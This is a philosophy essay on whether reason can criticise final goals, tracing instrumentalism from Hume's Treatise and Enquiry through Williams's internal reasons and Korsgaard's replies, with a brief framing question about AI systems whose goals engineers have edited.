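# Can Reason Criticise a Final Goal? Instrumentalism about Practical Reason, from Hume to Edited AI Systems

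## What it means to say that reason cannot criticise a final goal

Instrumentalism is the view that reasoning can show people how to get what they want and which of their wants depend on factual mistakes, but cannot show them that something they want for its own sake is the wrong thing to want. Philosophers usually trace the view to David Hume, the eighteenth-century Scottish philosopher, and often call it Humean, though scholars dispute whether Hume held it. Its opponents, many of whom draw on Aristotle or Kant, think that reasoning can also settle what is worth aiming at.

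In *Concerning Moral Sentiment*, an appendix to his *Enquiry concerning the Principles of Morals* (1751), Hume illustrates the idea with a series of questions. A man who is asked why he exercises will say that he wants to keep his health. If asked why he wants health, he will say that sickness is painful. If asked why he hates pain, he can give no reason, because avoiding pain "is an ultimate end, and is never referred to any other object". He might also say that he needs health to do his work, that he works to get money, and that he wants money because it buys pleasure, but he can give no further reason for wanting pleasure. Hume thinks the reasons must end somewhere, because nobody can want each thing only for the sake of some further thing, without end.

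Exercise is here an instrumental goal, something the man pursues because it helps him to reach another goal. Avoiding pain is a final goal (also called a "final end" or "terminal goal"), something he pursues for its own sake. Exercise may be a final goal for someone else, who runs for the love of running. An instrumental goal is easy to criticise. If running is wrecking the man's knees, his belief that it keeps him healthy is false, and once he learns this he can see that he should stop. His goal of avoiding pain rests on no such belief, because he does not hate pain as a way of getting something else. Instrumentalists conclude that a final goal which rests on no false belief has rational immunity, meaning that no reasoning can show it to be mistaken.

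The chain shows only that the man has no further goal to cite in defence of his hatred of pain. It does not by itself show that nothing else could count for or against a final goal. An opponent of Hume may reply that pain is bad, and that its badness is the man's reason for avoiding it.

The same question now arises about artificial intelligence. Engineers can change what an AI system pursues by training it further or editing its internal workings. Suppose they give a system a new final goal this way. Could the system conclude by reasoning that the goal is mistaken, and drop it? If final goals have rational immunity, it seems the system could not, however well it reasons.

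### Fitting together and having a reason

Instrumentalism is a thesis about practical reason, the capacity to decide through reflection what to do or aim at, as opposed to what to believe. Wallace and Kiesewetter (2024), in *Practical Reason*, call this capacity practical both in its subject, which is action, and in its outcome, since reflecting on what to do can move a person to do it.

Someone who asks what it would be rational for a person to do may be asking either of two questions. The first is whether the person's attitudes fit together. A requirement that they fit together is called a coherence requirement, and it applies whatever the attitudes are about. The second is what the person has reason to do, which is the question she asks herself when she deliberates and a friend tries to answer when giving her advice.

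*Instrumental Rationality* (2013), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, uses a case to separate the question of whether an agent's attitudes are coherent from the question of whether he has reason to act on them. A madman's strongest desire is to start a nuclear war, which he wants for its own sake. He knows that he will start it if, and only if, he forms the intention to press a certain button, so he forms that intention. His attitudes are fully coherent, and he would be less coherent if he dithered. On a desire-based theory, which derives an agent's reasons from his own strongest desires, he has reason to press the button, but on a value-based theory, which derives them from what is worth wanting whether or not anyone wants it, he presumably does not.

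A critic can therefore object to a final goal in two different ways, by saying that it clashes with the agent's other attitudes or that the agent has no reason to pursue it. The value-based theorist makes only the second objection to the madman's goal and does not need the first.

Humeans themselves can criticise a final goal for conflicting with the agent's other final goals. As Wallace and Kiesewetter explain, a desire for leisure may have to give way if satisfying it would frustrate a career that matters more to the person. Even the bare requirement to take the means to one's ends can lead someone to give up a goal. Suppose a woman intends to go to Alaska, believes that she will get there only if she decides now to fly, and refuses to fly. She can restore coherence by deciding to fly or by abandoning the trip, and the requirement leaves open which she should do. If she abandons the trip,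 nobody has shown her that going to Alaska was a mistaken goal. Likewise, the desire for leisure gives way only because the person happens to care more about the career. Rational immunity is therefore credible only as a claim about a final goal considered apart from its rivals, or about all of an agent's final goals taken together.

### Three claims that pass as Humean

The idea that final goals are immune to rational criticism gets much of its appeal from psychology. The word "Humean" causes confusion here because writers use it for at least three claims. The Humean theory of motivation is the psychological claim that beliefs lead to action only together with a desire. The Humean theory of reasons is a claim about justification, that what a person has reason to do depends on what that person desires. Instrumentalism is the claim that practical reason serves an agent's final goals and cannot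 itself assess them.

Someone can accept the theory of motivation and reject both of the others. Suppose a woman sees a stranger fall and hurt himself. She recognises his pain as a reason to help, comes to want to help him, and helps. She has a desire when she acts, as the theory of motivation requires. But she wants to help because she sees a reason to, so the reason can hardly depend on her already wanting to. The American philosopher Thomas Nagel made this point in *The Possibility of Altruism* (1970). Cullity and Gaut (1997), in the introduction to their collection *Ethics and Practical Reason*, restate it as a difference between what motivation consists of and what explains it. The woman's desire is part of her motivation, but it need not explain how she came to be motivated.

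Suppose that until that moment she had also had the final goal of never letting strangers trouble her. If recognising a reason can give her a desire, it can presumably also take one away. She could then find a final goal mistaken and lose it, without contradicting the theory of motivation. A Humean may insist that some older desire was involved all along, and perhaps it was, but showing this takes an argument that the theory of motivation does not supply.

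The Princeton philosopher Michael Smith holds such a combination of views. In *Rethinking the Moral Problem* (2024), he still explains every action by a desire for something for its own sake and a belief about means, but he denies that all such desires are "immune to reasoned criticism". In *The Moral Problem* (1994), he based this denial on the expectation that ideal reasoners would all end up with the same desires for things for their own sake. He now thinks that argument fails and argues instead from what it takes to be an ideal agent. The new argument is open to dispute, but the two views are consistent whether or not it works.

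Other Humeans think that Smith's theory of motivation concedes too much. Sinhababu (2008), in *A Treatise of Humean Nature*, adds a second principle, that reasoning can change a desire only if a desire is among the premises of the reasoning. On this stronger version, the woman's wish to help the stranger either came from a desire she already had or did not come from reasoning. This version is much closer to instrumentalism but does not amount to it, because reasoning that started from one of her desires could still overturn another. Sinhababu also presents the principle as a contingent truth about desire, which leaves open that other kinds of agents might reason differently.

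There is a more general reason to doubt any argument from motivation to immunity. Christine Korsgaard (1986) argues in *Skepticism about practical reason* that doubts about whether reason can motivate always presuppose a doubt about whether reason provides any guidance. If there were rational standards for what to pursue, Humean arguments could not show that those standards would fail to move a rational agent. Someone who thinks they would fail has usually already assumed that there are no such standards. If Korsgaard is right, a defender of immunity has to argue for that assumption directly.

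The theory of reasons is closer to instrumentalism. Cullity and Gaut suggest that the most common argument for tying all reasons to desires is based on Hume's view that desires held for no further reason cannot be rationally criticised. But someone can accept the theory without accepting Hume's view. The English philosopher Bernard Williams ties an agent's reasons to what already moves the agent, though he also counts vividly imagining an outcome as part of deliberation, and imagining it may change what the agent cares about.

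Donald Hubin (1999), in *What's Special About Humeanism*, uses "pure instrumentalism" to name only the thesis that whoever has a reason for an end has a reason for the means. He argues that this thesis is close to indisputable, and that it neither entails nor follows from the claim that reasons come from desires. Someone who believes in objective value can accept it and hold, for example, that because there is reason to relieve suffering, there is reason to buy the medicine. The thesis does not imply that reason cannot criticise final goals, so instrumentalists cannot defend that claim by pointing to how plausible the thesis is.

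### Which kind of instrumentalism would make final goals immune

The slogan that practical reason is only instrumental can be read in several ways, which have different implications for the madman.

On one reading, it is a claim about coherence: the only way to be incoherent in practical matters is to intend an end and refuse the means. This looks false. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives two counterexamples, a person who refuses to intend what she believes she ought to intend, and a person who intends two things while believing that doing one rules out the other. Even if the claim were true, it would not protect final goals from criticism, because the madman would be coherent but might still have no reason to start a war.

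The slogan may mean instead that all reasons derive from desires. This is stronger than the claim that all reasons are instrumental, which some value-based theorists accept. They can agree that the reason for an action is always that it helps to bring something about, and add that this thing must be valuable. If reasons derive from desires, only the madman's own desires can count against the war. If he wanted even more strongly that his daughter should grow up, he would have most reason to leave the button alone, and a desire-based theorist could criticise him for pressing it. The Humean view therefore allows criticism of one final goal among many. It exempts only the agent's strongest desires taken as a whole, or a final goal that has no rival in the agent at all.

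A third possibility is that all deliberation is about means. On this view, agents can find out what they want, but they can't deliberate further about what to pursue for its own sake. This claim leads most directly to the conclusion that final goals are immune to rational criticism, because it rules out the only kind of thinking in which an agent could find a final goal mistaken. People who believe in objective value will reject the claim, because it seems possible to think about whether something is valuable.

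The claim that we deliberate only about means protects final goals from criticism only if "means" is limited to what causes an end. Aristotle wrote that we deliberate about what promotes ends and not about ends, and some readers have therefore taken him for an instrumentalist. Cullity and Gaut find it more plausible that "what promotes an end" covers what the end consists in, as well as what causes it. For example, a person who wants a happy life has to work out what would count as one for her, and she may decide that the fame she has been chasing for its own sake is no part of it. If that is deliberation about means, then such deliberation can lead a person to give up a final goal.

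### Losing a goal through reasoning and losing it through a cause

Rational immunity rules out only one kind of change in a final goal, where an agent concludes through reasoning that the goal is mistaken and therefore drops it. Final goals can still change in other ways. A drug can remove a craving, a demagogue can stir up hatred in a crowd, and engineers can retrain an AI system to pursue something new.

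An example from Hubin illustrates the difference, though he uses it for another purpose. A man longs for the respect of his estranged brother. A psychosurgeon offers, free of charge, to operate on the brother's brain by force so that he respects the man. The man may well answer that he does not want respect he hasn't earned. The operation would give the brother the same attitude as a change of heart would, but the attitude would not be a response to anything he had noticed about the man.

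It is harder to say exactly which changes of motive count as reasoned. A change does not count merely because a thought caused it. Suppose a smoker reads that tobacco kills, faints from the shock, hits his head and wakes with no wish to smoke. A true belief caused him to lose the craving, but he did not lose it by reasoning. In their account of Williams, Cullity and Gaut require that the agent's grasp of a reason guide the new motive, and they exclude motives that are only an eccentric by-product of that grasp. This is surely the right kind of condition, but it depends largely on what "guide" means.

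Real conversions are seldom as clear as the smoker's. The philosopher Stephen Darwall describes a student, Roberta, who is shocked by a film about companies that brutally exploit poor workers and helps to organise a boycott, which nobody would have expected of her before. According to a review of Sinhababu's later book *Humean Nature* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, Darwall thinks that a desire-based theory cannot explain the change, since Roberta had no earlier desire to alleviate suffering. Sinhababu replies that she already wanted people not to suffer. If he is right, her final goals did not change, and the film gave her information relevant to one of them. If Darwall is right, she has a new final goal, but this is a problem for instrumentalism only if she reached that goal by reasoning. The film may instead have affected her much as a drug might.

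If someone keeps a goal after hearing an argument against it, that is little evidence that reason cannot criticise the goal. People often judge that they should do one thing and do another, like the reader in Wallace and Kiesewetter who spends another hour on a mystery novel while judging that she ought to return to her conference paper. Someone could likewise conclude, on good grounds, that one of her final goals was mistaken, and keep pursuing it out of habit or weakness. This would refute rational immunity even though her goal never changed.

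## Hume's scratched finger: why a desire cannot be contrary to reason

In *Of liberty and necessity*, a section of his *Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40), Hume argues that human actions have causes as regular as those that move physical bodies. Later in the same part of the book, he asks what these causes are. He denies that there is a struggle between reason and passion, which moralists had usually described when urging people to take the side of reason. By a "passion" he means any emotion or desire, however mild. He sets out to prove that reason alone can never move anyone to act, and that it can never oppose a passion in deciding what someone does.

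### Why reasoning alone moves nobody

Hume divides reasoning into two kinds. Demonstration compares ideas with one another, as in arithmetic. Probable reasoning draws on experience to find out what exists and what causes what.

Hume argues that a sum alone cannot move anyone to act, and gives the example of a merchant who adds up his accounts with another person to find out how much he must pay to settle his debt. The total matters to the merchant only because he wants to pay. A clerk with no interest in the debt could get the same total and do nothing about it.

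Probable reasoning has more influence, since people use it to work out how to get what they want. Someone who expects a thing to be painful wants to avoid it, and so comes to want to avoid whatever would cause it. Reasoning identifies those causes, so different reasoning leads to different actions. But Hume thinks that this reasoning only directs an impulse that the prospect of pain has already produced. If a woman does not care about a cause or its effect, learning that one produces the other will not make her care about either.

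He infers that reasoning cannot hold anyone back. Only an impulse in the opposite direction can check a desire, and any such impulse could have produced an action if it had met no resistance. The inertness argument, set out in full, is this:

1. All reasoning either compares ideas or discovers matters of fact, chiefly causes and effects.
2. Comparing ideas does not by itself move anyone to act.
3. Discovering causes and effects does not move anyone who is indifferent to both.
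4. So reasoning alone never produces a volition (an act of will).
5. Only something that could produce a volition by itself can oppose a passion.
6. So reasoning alone never opposes a passion.

Hume writes here that reason "is, and ought only to be the slave of the passions", a remark whose meaning scholars still dispute.

The claim about causes and effects is less secure than it looks. Elsewhere in the *Treatise*, Hume holds that believing pleasure or pain is coming can produce a desire or an aversion. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hume's Moral Philosophy*, this seems to mean that some causal beliefs cause motivating passions. Hume also thinks that only experience can show what causes what, so he cannot rule out in advance that a belief might produce a desire.

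A defender can answer that the belief affects only people who already want to avoid pain. But the belief may not need an earlier desire. Perhaps the human mind is simply made so that believing something will hurt leads a person to want to avoid it. Hume accepts connections of this sort. The philosopher Kieran Setiya gives the example of love, and Persu's *Instrumentelle Rationalität und Skeptizismus* (2023) defends his reading of Hume. Hume thinks that love leads to a wish for the loved person's good because of the mind's original constitution, which is not itself a desire. If love can make people benevolent in this way, judging a goal worthless could presumably make them give it up.

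Hume would not call that change reasoning, because he recognises only two kinds of reasoning and neither ends in a new desire or the loss of an old one. Millgram (1995), in *Was Hume a Humean?*, objects that this begs the question, because anyone who believes in practical reasoning will regard it as a third kind, and Hume gives no argument that there are only two.

Even a sound version of the argument would not show that goals are immune to rational criticism, because people can conclude that a goal is mistaken and still pursue it.

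### Calm passions

Most people would say that they have sometimes fought a passion with reason, and sometimes lost. Hume would describe such a fight as a conflict between two desires. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *David Hume* gives the example of a woman who values her health, knows that another piece of cake will harm it, and eats the cake. On Hume's account, her desire for the cake overcame her desire for health, which she hardly felt.

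Hume calls such desires calm passions. They cause so little disturbance that people know them more by their effects than by any feeling. Reasoning is also calm, so people who judge by how things feel mistake these desires for reason. Some of them are instincts "originally implanted in our natures", such as benevolence, resentment, the love of life and kindness to children. Hume also counts a general appetite for good and aversion to evil among the calm passions. Nobody reasoned their way to loving life, but Hume does not treat this as a defect. On his view, reasoning by itself never supplies a final goal, so no final goal has a better origin.

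A calm passion can be strong. Hume observes that once a desire has become a settled principle of action, it may govern everything a person does without agitating her, because nothing in her resists it any longer. People call it strength of mind when calm passions prevail over violent ones, and Hume doubts that anyone's calm passions always do. The same good arouses a violent passion when it is near and a calm one when it is remote, which helps to explain why people so often eat the cake on the table at the expense of their health in old age.

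Qu asks, in *Hume's (Ad Hoc?) Appeal to the Calm Passions*, whether Hume brings in calm passions merely to save his theory. The suspicion is reasonable, because if a calm passion shows itself only in what a person does, Hume can suppose there is one whenever somebody seems to act on reason alone, and no behaviour could count against him. Still, people do have desires they seldom feel. A father may go for weeks without a surge of affection for his children while arranging his life around them. So Hume can credibly explain what happens when someone turns down the cake, but he needs the inertness argument to show that his explanation is the right one.

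### Why a passion cannot be false

Hume has a separate argument that, if it worked, would establish rational immunity directly. A belief that it is raining represents the weather, and is false if the weather is dry. A passion, he claims, represents nothing. It is an "original existence", meaning it is not a copy of anything else. When he is angry, his anger no more refers to something beyond itself than his being thirsty or more than five feet tall does. A friend's betrayal may have made him angry, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, but on Hume's view the anger is a response to the betrayal without representing it.

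The usual name for this is the representation argument:

1. Something is contrary to reason only if it represents something and disagrees with what it represents.
2. A passion represents nothing.
3. So a passion cannot be contrary to reason.

By the same argument, a passion cannot agree with reason either. Later in the *Treatise*, Hume extends this argument to volitions and actions.

He illustrates the conclusion with three preferences. It is not contrary to reason, he writes, to prefer "the destruction of the whole world to the scratching of my finger", to choose his own total ruin to spare a stranger the slightest unease, or to prefer what he admits is his lesser good to his greater. The second preference is absurdly selfless and the third is merely imprudent, so Hume is not defending selfishness in particular. He also thinks there are grounds for condemning someone who would let the world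 perish to save his finger. On his view, people condemn such a man because they care about one another, and a being entirely indifferent to human suffering would have no preference between the two outcomes.

### Desires that rest on a mistake

Hume allows that a passion can be called unreasonable in two cases. It may depend on a belief in something that does not exist, as when a child fears a monster under the bed, or the person may choose means that will not achieve the end. Hume says that he may long for a fruit because he thinks it delicious, but that his longing stops once someone convinces him it is not. He may also want to do something only because he thinks it will get him something else, and he will lose interest when he learns that it won't. Bernard Williams later made correcting such false beliefs central to his revision of Hume.

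Even in these cases, Hume insists that it is strictly speaking the judgement that is unreasonable, not the passion. Millgram shows why this matters with the example of wanting a persimmon and then realising that it is unripe and will taste chalky. Most people would stop wanting it, but someone who goes on wanting it makes no mistake by Hume's standards, because he no longer believes anything false and a desire cannot be false. When the desire fades, as it usually does, that is only because the human mind happens to work that way. Millgram adds that Hume expected exceptions. Someone already on the way to the shop, for example, may still want to go there after remembering that it has no ripe persimmons.

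### Can a desire be unfitting?

The representation argument assumes that to be contrary to reason is to disagree with the facts. This is not true even of beliefs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a driver who wrongly believes that his road leads to Memphis. If he has what seems to him conclusive evidence, and the belief fits with everything else he believes, it is false but not irrational. A gambler who is certain, on no evidence, that the next card will be an ace is irrational even if he turns out to be right. So the fact that desires cannot be false does not show that they cannot be unreasonable. Intentions are neither true nor false, yet a woman seems to be making a mistake of reason if she intends to spend Christmas Day in Rome and also intends to spend it in Oslo, knowing that she cannot do both.

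A passion also seems to represent something. Hume's longing is for fruit, and anger at a friend is about what the friend did. A defender of Hume can admit this and say that a desire has an object but does not represent the world as being any particular way. If a man wants the rain to stop and it continues, his desire is unsatisfied but not false. This version of the premise is better, and it does not depend on Hume's talk of copies.

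But an attitude can fit or fail to fit its object without being true or false in the way a belief is. Fear fits what is dangerous. A man who fears a spider he knows is harmless has no false belief about it, but his fear is still misplaced. Millgram similarly asks why a state of mind could not both respond to how things are and move a person to act, as emotions seem to. Perhaps a desire fits its object when the object is worth wanting. If so, preferring the destruction of the world to a scratched finger would also be misplaced, whatever the person believed.

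Humeans will answer that danger is an ordinary fact, the likelihood of harm, and that no comparable fact exists about what is worth wanting. They may be right, but the second claim is about value and needs its own defence, because Hume cannot derive it from the observation that desires do not copy anything.

Millgram offers an explanation of why Hume found his premise so natural. Hume thought of ideas as something like mental pictures, which are about things because they resemble them and derive from them. But the picture may be the same whether a person imagines a golden mountain, believes in one or wants one. Writing "belief" across the top would only make it a picture of a different scene, with writing in the sky. In the *Treatise*, Hume therefore distinguished such states by how vivid they are, with beliefs more vivid than imaginings and memories more vivid than beliefs. Desire has no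 place on this scale, because more evidence makes a belief more vivid without turning it into a desire, and a desire that grows fainter does not become a belief. So Hume had to say that desires are not pictures at all.

Hardly anyone now accepts this theory of ideas, and Millgram concludes that modern instrumentalists cannot adapt Hume's arguments. This goes a little too far, because the point about unsatisfied desires does not depend on the theory's mental pictures. Without it, though, Humeans need new arguments for their premises. Hume himself seems to have had second thoughts. In an appendix to the *Treatise* he withdrew the claim that two ideas of the same object can differ only in vividness, and he left the representation argument out of the later *Enquiry concerning the Principles of Morals*.

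### Where the questions stop

The *Enquiry* contains the chain of questions about exercise, health and pain. Hume presents it as the last of five considerations against the view that reason is the only source of morality. He wants to show that people value virtue for its own sake because of a feeling, and he argues that the same is true of everything else they value for its own sake. The argument seems to be this:

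1. People want some things only for the sake of other things.
2. Such a chain cannot go on without end.
3. So people want at least one thing for its own sake.
4. Reasoning can support wanting something only by showing that it leads to something else the person wants.
5. So reasoning cannot support wanting what a person wants for its own sake.

The first three steps are hard to deny. The weak step is the claim that reasoning can support a desire only by connecting it to another desire. This is close to what instrumentalists are trying to prove, and the chain of questions does nothing to establish it.

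Reasons for belief also come to an end. If someone asks a woman why she thinks there is a heron in her garden, she will say that she can see it. If they then ask why she trusts her eyes, she may have nothing to add. But a neighbour could still show that she is wrong by walking up to the heron and finding that it is plastic. Her belief is open to criticism even though she has no further reason to give for it, and the same may be true of a final goal.

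Hume would reply that the woman's belief can be wrong because there is a fact about what is in the garden, whereas a final goal is desirable, he says, because of its "immediate accord or agreement with human sentiment and affection". By reasoning, people discover things as they are. By what he calls taste, they colour those things with their own feelings and in a manner create something new. If so, there is no fact that someone who hates pain is mistaken about in hating it. The standard of taste also depends, he says, on the constitution of the animal that has it. A creature with other feelings might therefore give other final answers to his questions, and nothing in the *Enquiry* suggests that it would be reasoning badly. But this is a theory of what value is, and an opponent can reject it while accepting that the questions stop where Hume says they do.

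### Was Hume an instrumentalist?

Instrumentalists think that reason has authority over the choice of means. Several scholars deny that Hume conceded even this. They read him as a sceptic about practical reason, who thought that no action or desire could be contrary to reason. His text does not settle the matter. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that he never says whether it is contrary to reason to ignore the known means to one's end, as when a man wants to escape a burning hotel and knows the way out, but stays.

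Millgram defends the sceptical reading on the ground that Hume's arguments in the *Treatise*, if valid, make no exception for means. The inertness argument would prove that no reasoning ends in a decision, and the representation argument would prove that no desire is right or wrong by the standards of reason. Hume's image of reason as the slave of the passions also fits this reading better, because reason would be commanding the passions if it could require a person who wants an end to want the means.

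Those who read Hume as an instrumentalist often point out that he says only that reason "alone" is powerless, which seems to leave room for reasoning that starts from a desire. Millgram replies that all reasoning, except perhaps in mathematics, has to start from something. If needing a desire as a premise meant that reason was not acting alone, Hume would have discovered nothing special about action.

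The American philosopher Jean Hampton reaches the same conclusion with a different argument. As Persu reports, she accepts that for Hume people can calculate how to get what they want, but she thinks he gives the result no authority over them. Hume can call a spendthrift imprudent, but this is not to say that she is mistaken, and Hampton thinks that calling someone irrational has to mean that they are mistaken.

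*The Normativity of Instrumental Reason* (Korsgaard 1997) adds two arguments, which Mason reconstructs in *Hume and Humeans on Practical Reason* (2005). The first starts from the idea that a rational agent takes the means to her end because she sees that she must. Hume thinks all necessity is causal, so he can say that a desire causes her to take the means, but not that she is guided by the thought that reason requires it. The second argument is that Hume identifies a person's end with what she wants most, and what she wants most with what she actually pursues. On that view nobody could fail to pursue her end, so the principle that we should take the means to our ends would require nothing of us, because we could not break it.

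Mason doubts that these arguments are decisive, because they assume that any standard for practical thought must be a standard of rationality. She draws on Elizabeth Radcliffe, who does read Hume as an instrumentalist. In Radcliffe's example, a woman feels that cruelty is vicious and works out that boasting about her success would be cruel to her friend. She concludes that she ought not to boast. Her reasoning is practical because it can lead to action. If she boasts anyway, Hume can criticise her for falling short of virtue but not for irrationality.

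Setiya rejects the sceptical reading without accepting the instrumentalist one. Hume denied that reason leads people to infer effects from causes, but he did not conclude that they should stop inferring them. Setiya takes a similar view of Hume's refusal to apply the word "reason" to practical thinking. It leaves open that people can think well or badly about what to do, and for Hume they think well to the extent that they show virtues such as prudence, temperance and industry. Someone who lacked these virtues would be thinking badly about what to do, however efficiently she pursued her ends. Setiya calls this "a radical anti-instrumentalism".

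The sceptics seem to have the better case about the *Treatise*, where Hume says that actions and volitions cannot be contrary to reason. The *Enquiry* is harder to classify. Millgram himself finds its argument about exercise and health distinctly instrumentalist, and suggests that Hume may have changed his mind. Mason notes that even Hubin, who defends a Humean theory, does not credit Hume with a theory of practical rationality.

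If the sceptical reading is right, Hume's arguments in the *Treatise* rule out rational criticism of foolish choices of means as well as of final goals, so an instrumentalist who wants to criticise those choices needs a different argument. If Setiya is right, Hume can fault the man who would let the world perish to save his finger, and fault him for how he thinks about what to do. It is less clear whether the man could come to agree with this criticism by thinking it over, since Hume traces all such judgements to feelings that the man may not have.

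## Owen Wingrave and the glass of petrol: Williams on internal reasons

Much of the dispute over Hume is about whether thinking can give people new concerns or rid them of old ones. Bernard Williams approached the dispute differently, by asking what makes it true that someone has a reason to do something. In *Internal and External Reasons* (1979), he argued that people's reasons always depend on what already moves them, but he had a much broader view than Hume of what reasoning can do.

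Williams distinguishes two interpretations of the sentence "Tom has a reason to leave." On the internal interpretation, it is true only if Tom has some motive that leaving would serve. On the external interpretation, it can be true whatever his motives are. Williams speaks of internal and external reasons for short, but he doubts that there are any external ones.

### The glass of petrol

On the simplest version of the internal interpretation, a person has a reason to do something if and only if doing it would satisfy one of his desires. Williams calls this the "sub-Humean model", because Hume's own views were more complicated, and he sets out to improve it. He keeps the idea that reasons are relative to the agent's motivational set, which contains everything in the agent that can move him to act. His first proposition is that a claim that someone has an internal reason is false if that person's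 set lacks a suitable element.

Not everything in the set provides a reason, though. Suppose a man wants a gin and tonic and believes that the stuff in front of him is gin, when it is in fact petrol. It would be very odd to say that he has a reason to mix it with tonic and drink it, and more natural to say that he thinks he has a reason but has none. Yet if he drinks it, his desire and his belief explain what he did just as they would have if the stuff had been gin. Williams refuses to conclude from this that the man had a reason, because that would imply that internal reasons only help to explain what people do and have nothing to do with whether they are being rational.

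His second proposition is therefore that an element of the set gives no reason for an action if the element depends on a false belief, or if the agent is wrong to think that the action would serve it. The petrol case illustrates both conditions. The man's desire to drink what is in front of him depends on the false belief that it is gin. His desire for gin does not depend on that belief, but drinking petrol would not satisfy it. Hume would have blamed the man's judgement and refused to call his desire unreasonable. Williams does not have to decide whether the desire is unreasonable, because he asks only what the man has reason to do. He adds that the man still acts rationally relative to his beliefs.

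It follows that people can be wrong about their own reasons, which is the third proposition. They may think they have a reason when they do not, like the man with the petrol, or have one without knowing it. If the gin is in the next glass, the man has a reason to drink from that glass, though he does not know it. Williams requires the unknown fact to bear fairly closely on what the person is doing; otherwise we should say only that he would have a reason if he knew.

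A person may also be unaware of something in his own set. An unconscious desire can make him do things that satisfy it only symbolically. The desire then explains his behaviour but need not give him a reason for it, because the behaviour isn't an answer to any question he could ask himself on the basis of that desire.

### What deliberation can do

The fourth proposition is that people can discover their internal reasons by deliberating. The range of reasons the theory allows therefore depends on what counts as deliberation, which Williams understands broadly.

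Williams does not count merely discovering a means to an end as practical reasoning. A man who learns that a train goes to his sister's town has only learned a fact. He reasons practically when he concludes that he should take the train because it is the cheapest or most pleasant way to get there. His other concerns affect this conclusion because they determine how much he minds the expense or discomfort.

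Deliberation can also fit a person's aims together. A woman who wants to sail round the world and run a school may see that she can do one before the other. If she cannot do both, she can consider which matters more to her, and Williams insists that she can do this without supposing that the two goals supply different amounts of a single thing, such as pleasure. Deliberating can also make a vague aim specific. Someone who wants an entertaining evening has to decide what such an evening would consist in, and Williams calls the answer a constitutive solution.

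Finally, imagination can create or remove desires. A man may want some change because he has never thought hard enough about what it would be like, and he may lose the desire when he pictures it more concretely, perhaps with other people's help. Deliberation can therefore remove elements from the motivational set as well as add them, and Williams warns against thinking of the set as fixed. He also warns against limiting it to desires in the ordinary sense, since it includes loyalties, projects, patterns of emotional reaction and dispositions to value some things over others, many of which are not selfish.

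Queloz (2024), in *Internalism from the ethnographic stance*, quotes the formula Williams came to prefer: a person has a reason to do something only if there is a sound deliberative route from his motivational set to his doing it. A sound route is reasoning free of false belief, and the person need not have followed it yet.

Queloz argues that Williams did not mean that people should decide what to do by inspecting their own motives. Someone who believes that every human being deserves equal consideration does not think this depends on how she happens to feel, and she would misunderstand her own belief if she tried to support it by citing her desires. On Williams's view, she needs certain dispositions to see the belief as a reason to act, but those dispositions need not appear in her thinking. Queloz compares them to her eyes, which she needs in order to see anything but which do not appear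 in what she sees.

### Why Owen Wingrave has no reason to enlist

In a Henry James story that Benjamin Britten turned into an opera, Owen Wingrave's family tell him that he must join the army because all the men in the family have been soldiers and family pride requires it. Owen hates everything about military life. Williams supposes that nothing in Owen's motivational set would lead him to enlist, however well he deliberated. Even if the family knew this, they would still claim that there is a reason for him to enlist, so they must mean an external reason.

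The case also shows that external reasons, if they exist, need not have anything to do with morality. Kant's categorical imperative is a demand that applies to people whatever they want, and Kant thought that only morality makes such demands. The Wingraves, however, appeal to honour and tradition.

Williams's argument that there are none goes roughly as follows:

1. If something is a reason for Owen to enlist, then he could enlist for that reason, and the reason would help to explain why he did.
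2. Only something that motivates a person can explain what he intentionally does.
3. An external reason would exist even while Owen had no motive to enlist, so it could not by itself explain his enlisting.
4. His coming to believe that he had this reason might explain it, since someone who believes this has acquired a motive.
5. But he must come to believe it because he is thinking about the matter correctly. So if the claim about his reason is true, he would come to have the motive by deliberating rationally, whatever his motives were at the start.
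6. Rational deliberation starts from the motives that a person already has, and none of Owen's leads to enlisting. If one did, he would have had an internal reason all along.
7. So the claim that he has an external reason is false.

The fifth step requires correct thinking, which rules out some ways Owen might change. His family's moving speeches might leave him both eager to enlist and convinced that he has a reason to. This would not show that his family was right, because the speeches might have had the same effect even if he had no reason to enlist.

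A defender of external reasons might answer that rational people are generally disposed to do whatever they believe they have reason to do, so Owen would be motivated to enlist once he believed his family. Williams replies that this explains how the belief could move Owen, but not what he would be believing or how it could be true. If he believes that rational deliberation would lead him to enlist, his disposition to act on that belief does not make it true.

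The argument resembles Hume's claim that reasoning alone moves nobody, and Williams acknowledges Hume's influence. But he thinks Hume's question, whether reason can give rise to a motive, is unclear. In one sense reason obviously can, because deliberation produces new motives from old ones. He denies only that it could produce a motive with no rational relation to anything already in the agent.

### Cruel or selfish, but not irrational

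In *Recent Work on Internal and External Reasons*, John Brunero discusses a harsher example from Williams. A man treats his wife badly, and none of his motives could lead him, through sound deliberation, to be nicer to her. On Williams's view, he has no reason to be nicer. Many people find this hard to accept because morality seems to give people reasons whether or not they care about it.

Williams lets critics tell such a man that he is inconsiderate, cruel, selfish or imprudent, or that everything would be much nicer if he changed. All of this may be true. Williams objects only when the critic insists that the man has a reason he is ignoring, because this suggests that the man is being irrational. Williams calls this suggestion "bluff" when the critic has given up any claim that the man could reach a motive by deliberating. The critic is then claiming the authority of reasoning without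 being able to describe any reasoning that would lead the man to change.

Most people who talk this way are not bluffing. Someone who tells a sick man he has a reason to take his medicine, although he denies caring about his health, probably thinks that at some level he must want to be well. If so, she is making an optimistic claim about his internal reasons. Queloz mentions another possibility, which Miranda Fricker has developed from Williams's later work. Telling someone he has a reason may help to make it true. If the husband wants the speaker's respect, learning what she expects may lead him to care about how he treats his wife, and her claim, which was false when she made it, would then become true.

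Williams's position therefore differs from the instrumentalist's. In the questions and answers that end his paper, he says that rationality need not be egoistic or purely a matter of means and ends. He rules out only a kind of rationality that is in no way relative to the agent's existing motives. He also says that an egoist who fails to pursue unselfish ends is not necessarily irrational, and that his fault is usually something other than irrationality.

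### Could reason itself belong to the motivational set?

Korsgaard replied to Williams in her 1986 paper, which argued that doubts about reason's power to motivate rest on doubts about its content. As Russell explains in *Practical Reason and Motivational Scepticism*, she agrees that reasons must be able to motivate, but takes this to mean that they must be able to motivate people who are thinking rationally. Rage, grief or illness can prevent people from responding even to reasons they recognise. So a consideration may be a reason for Owen even if it doesn't motivate him.

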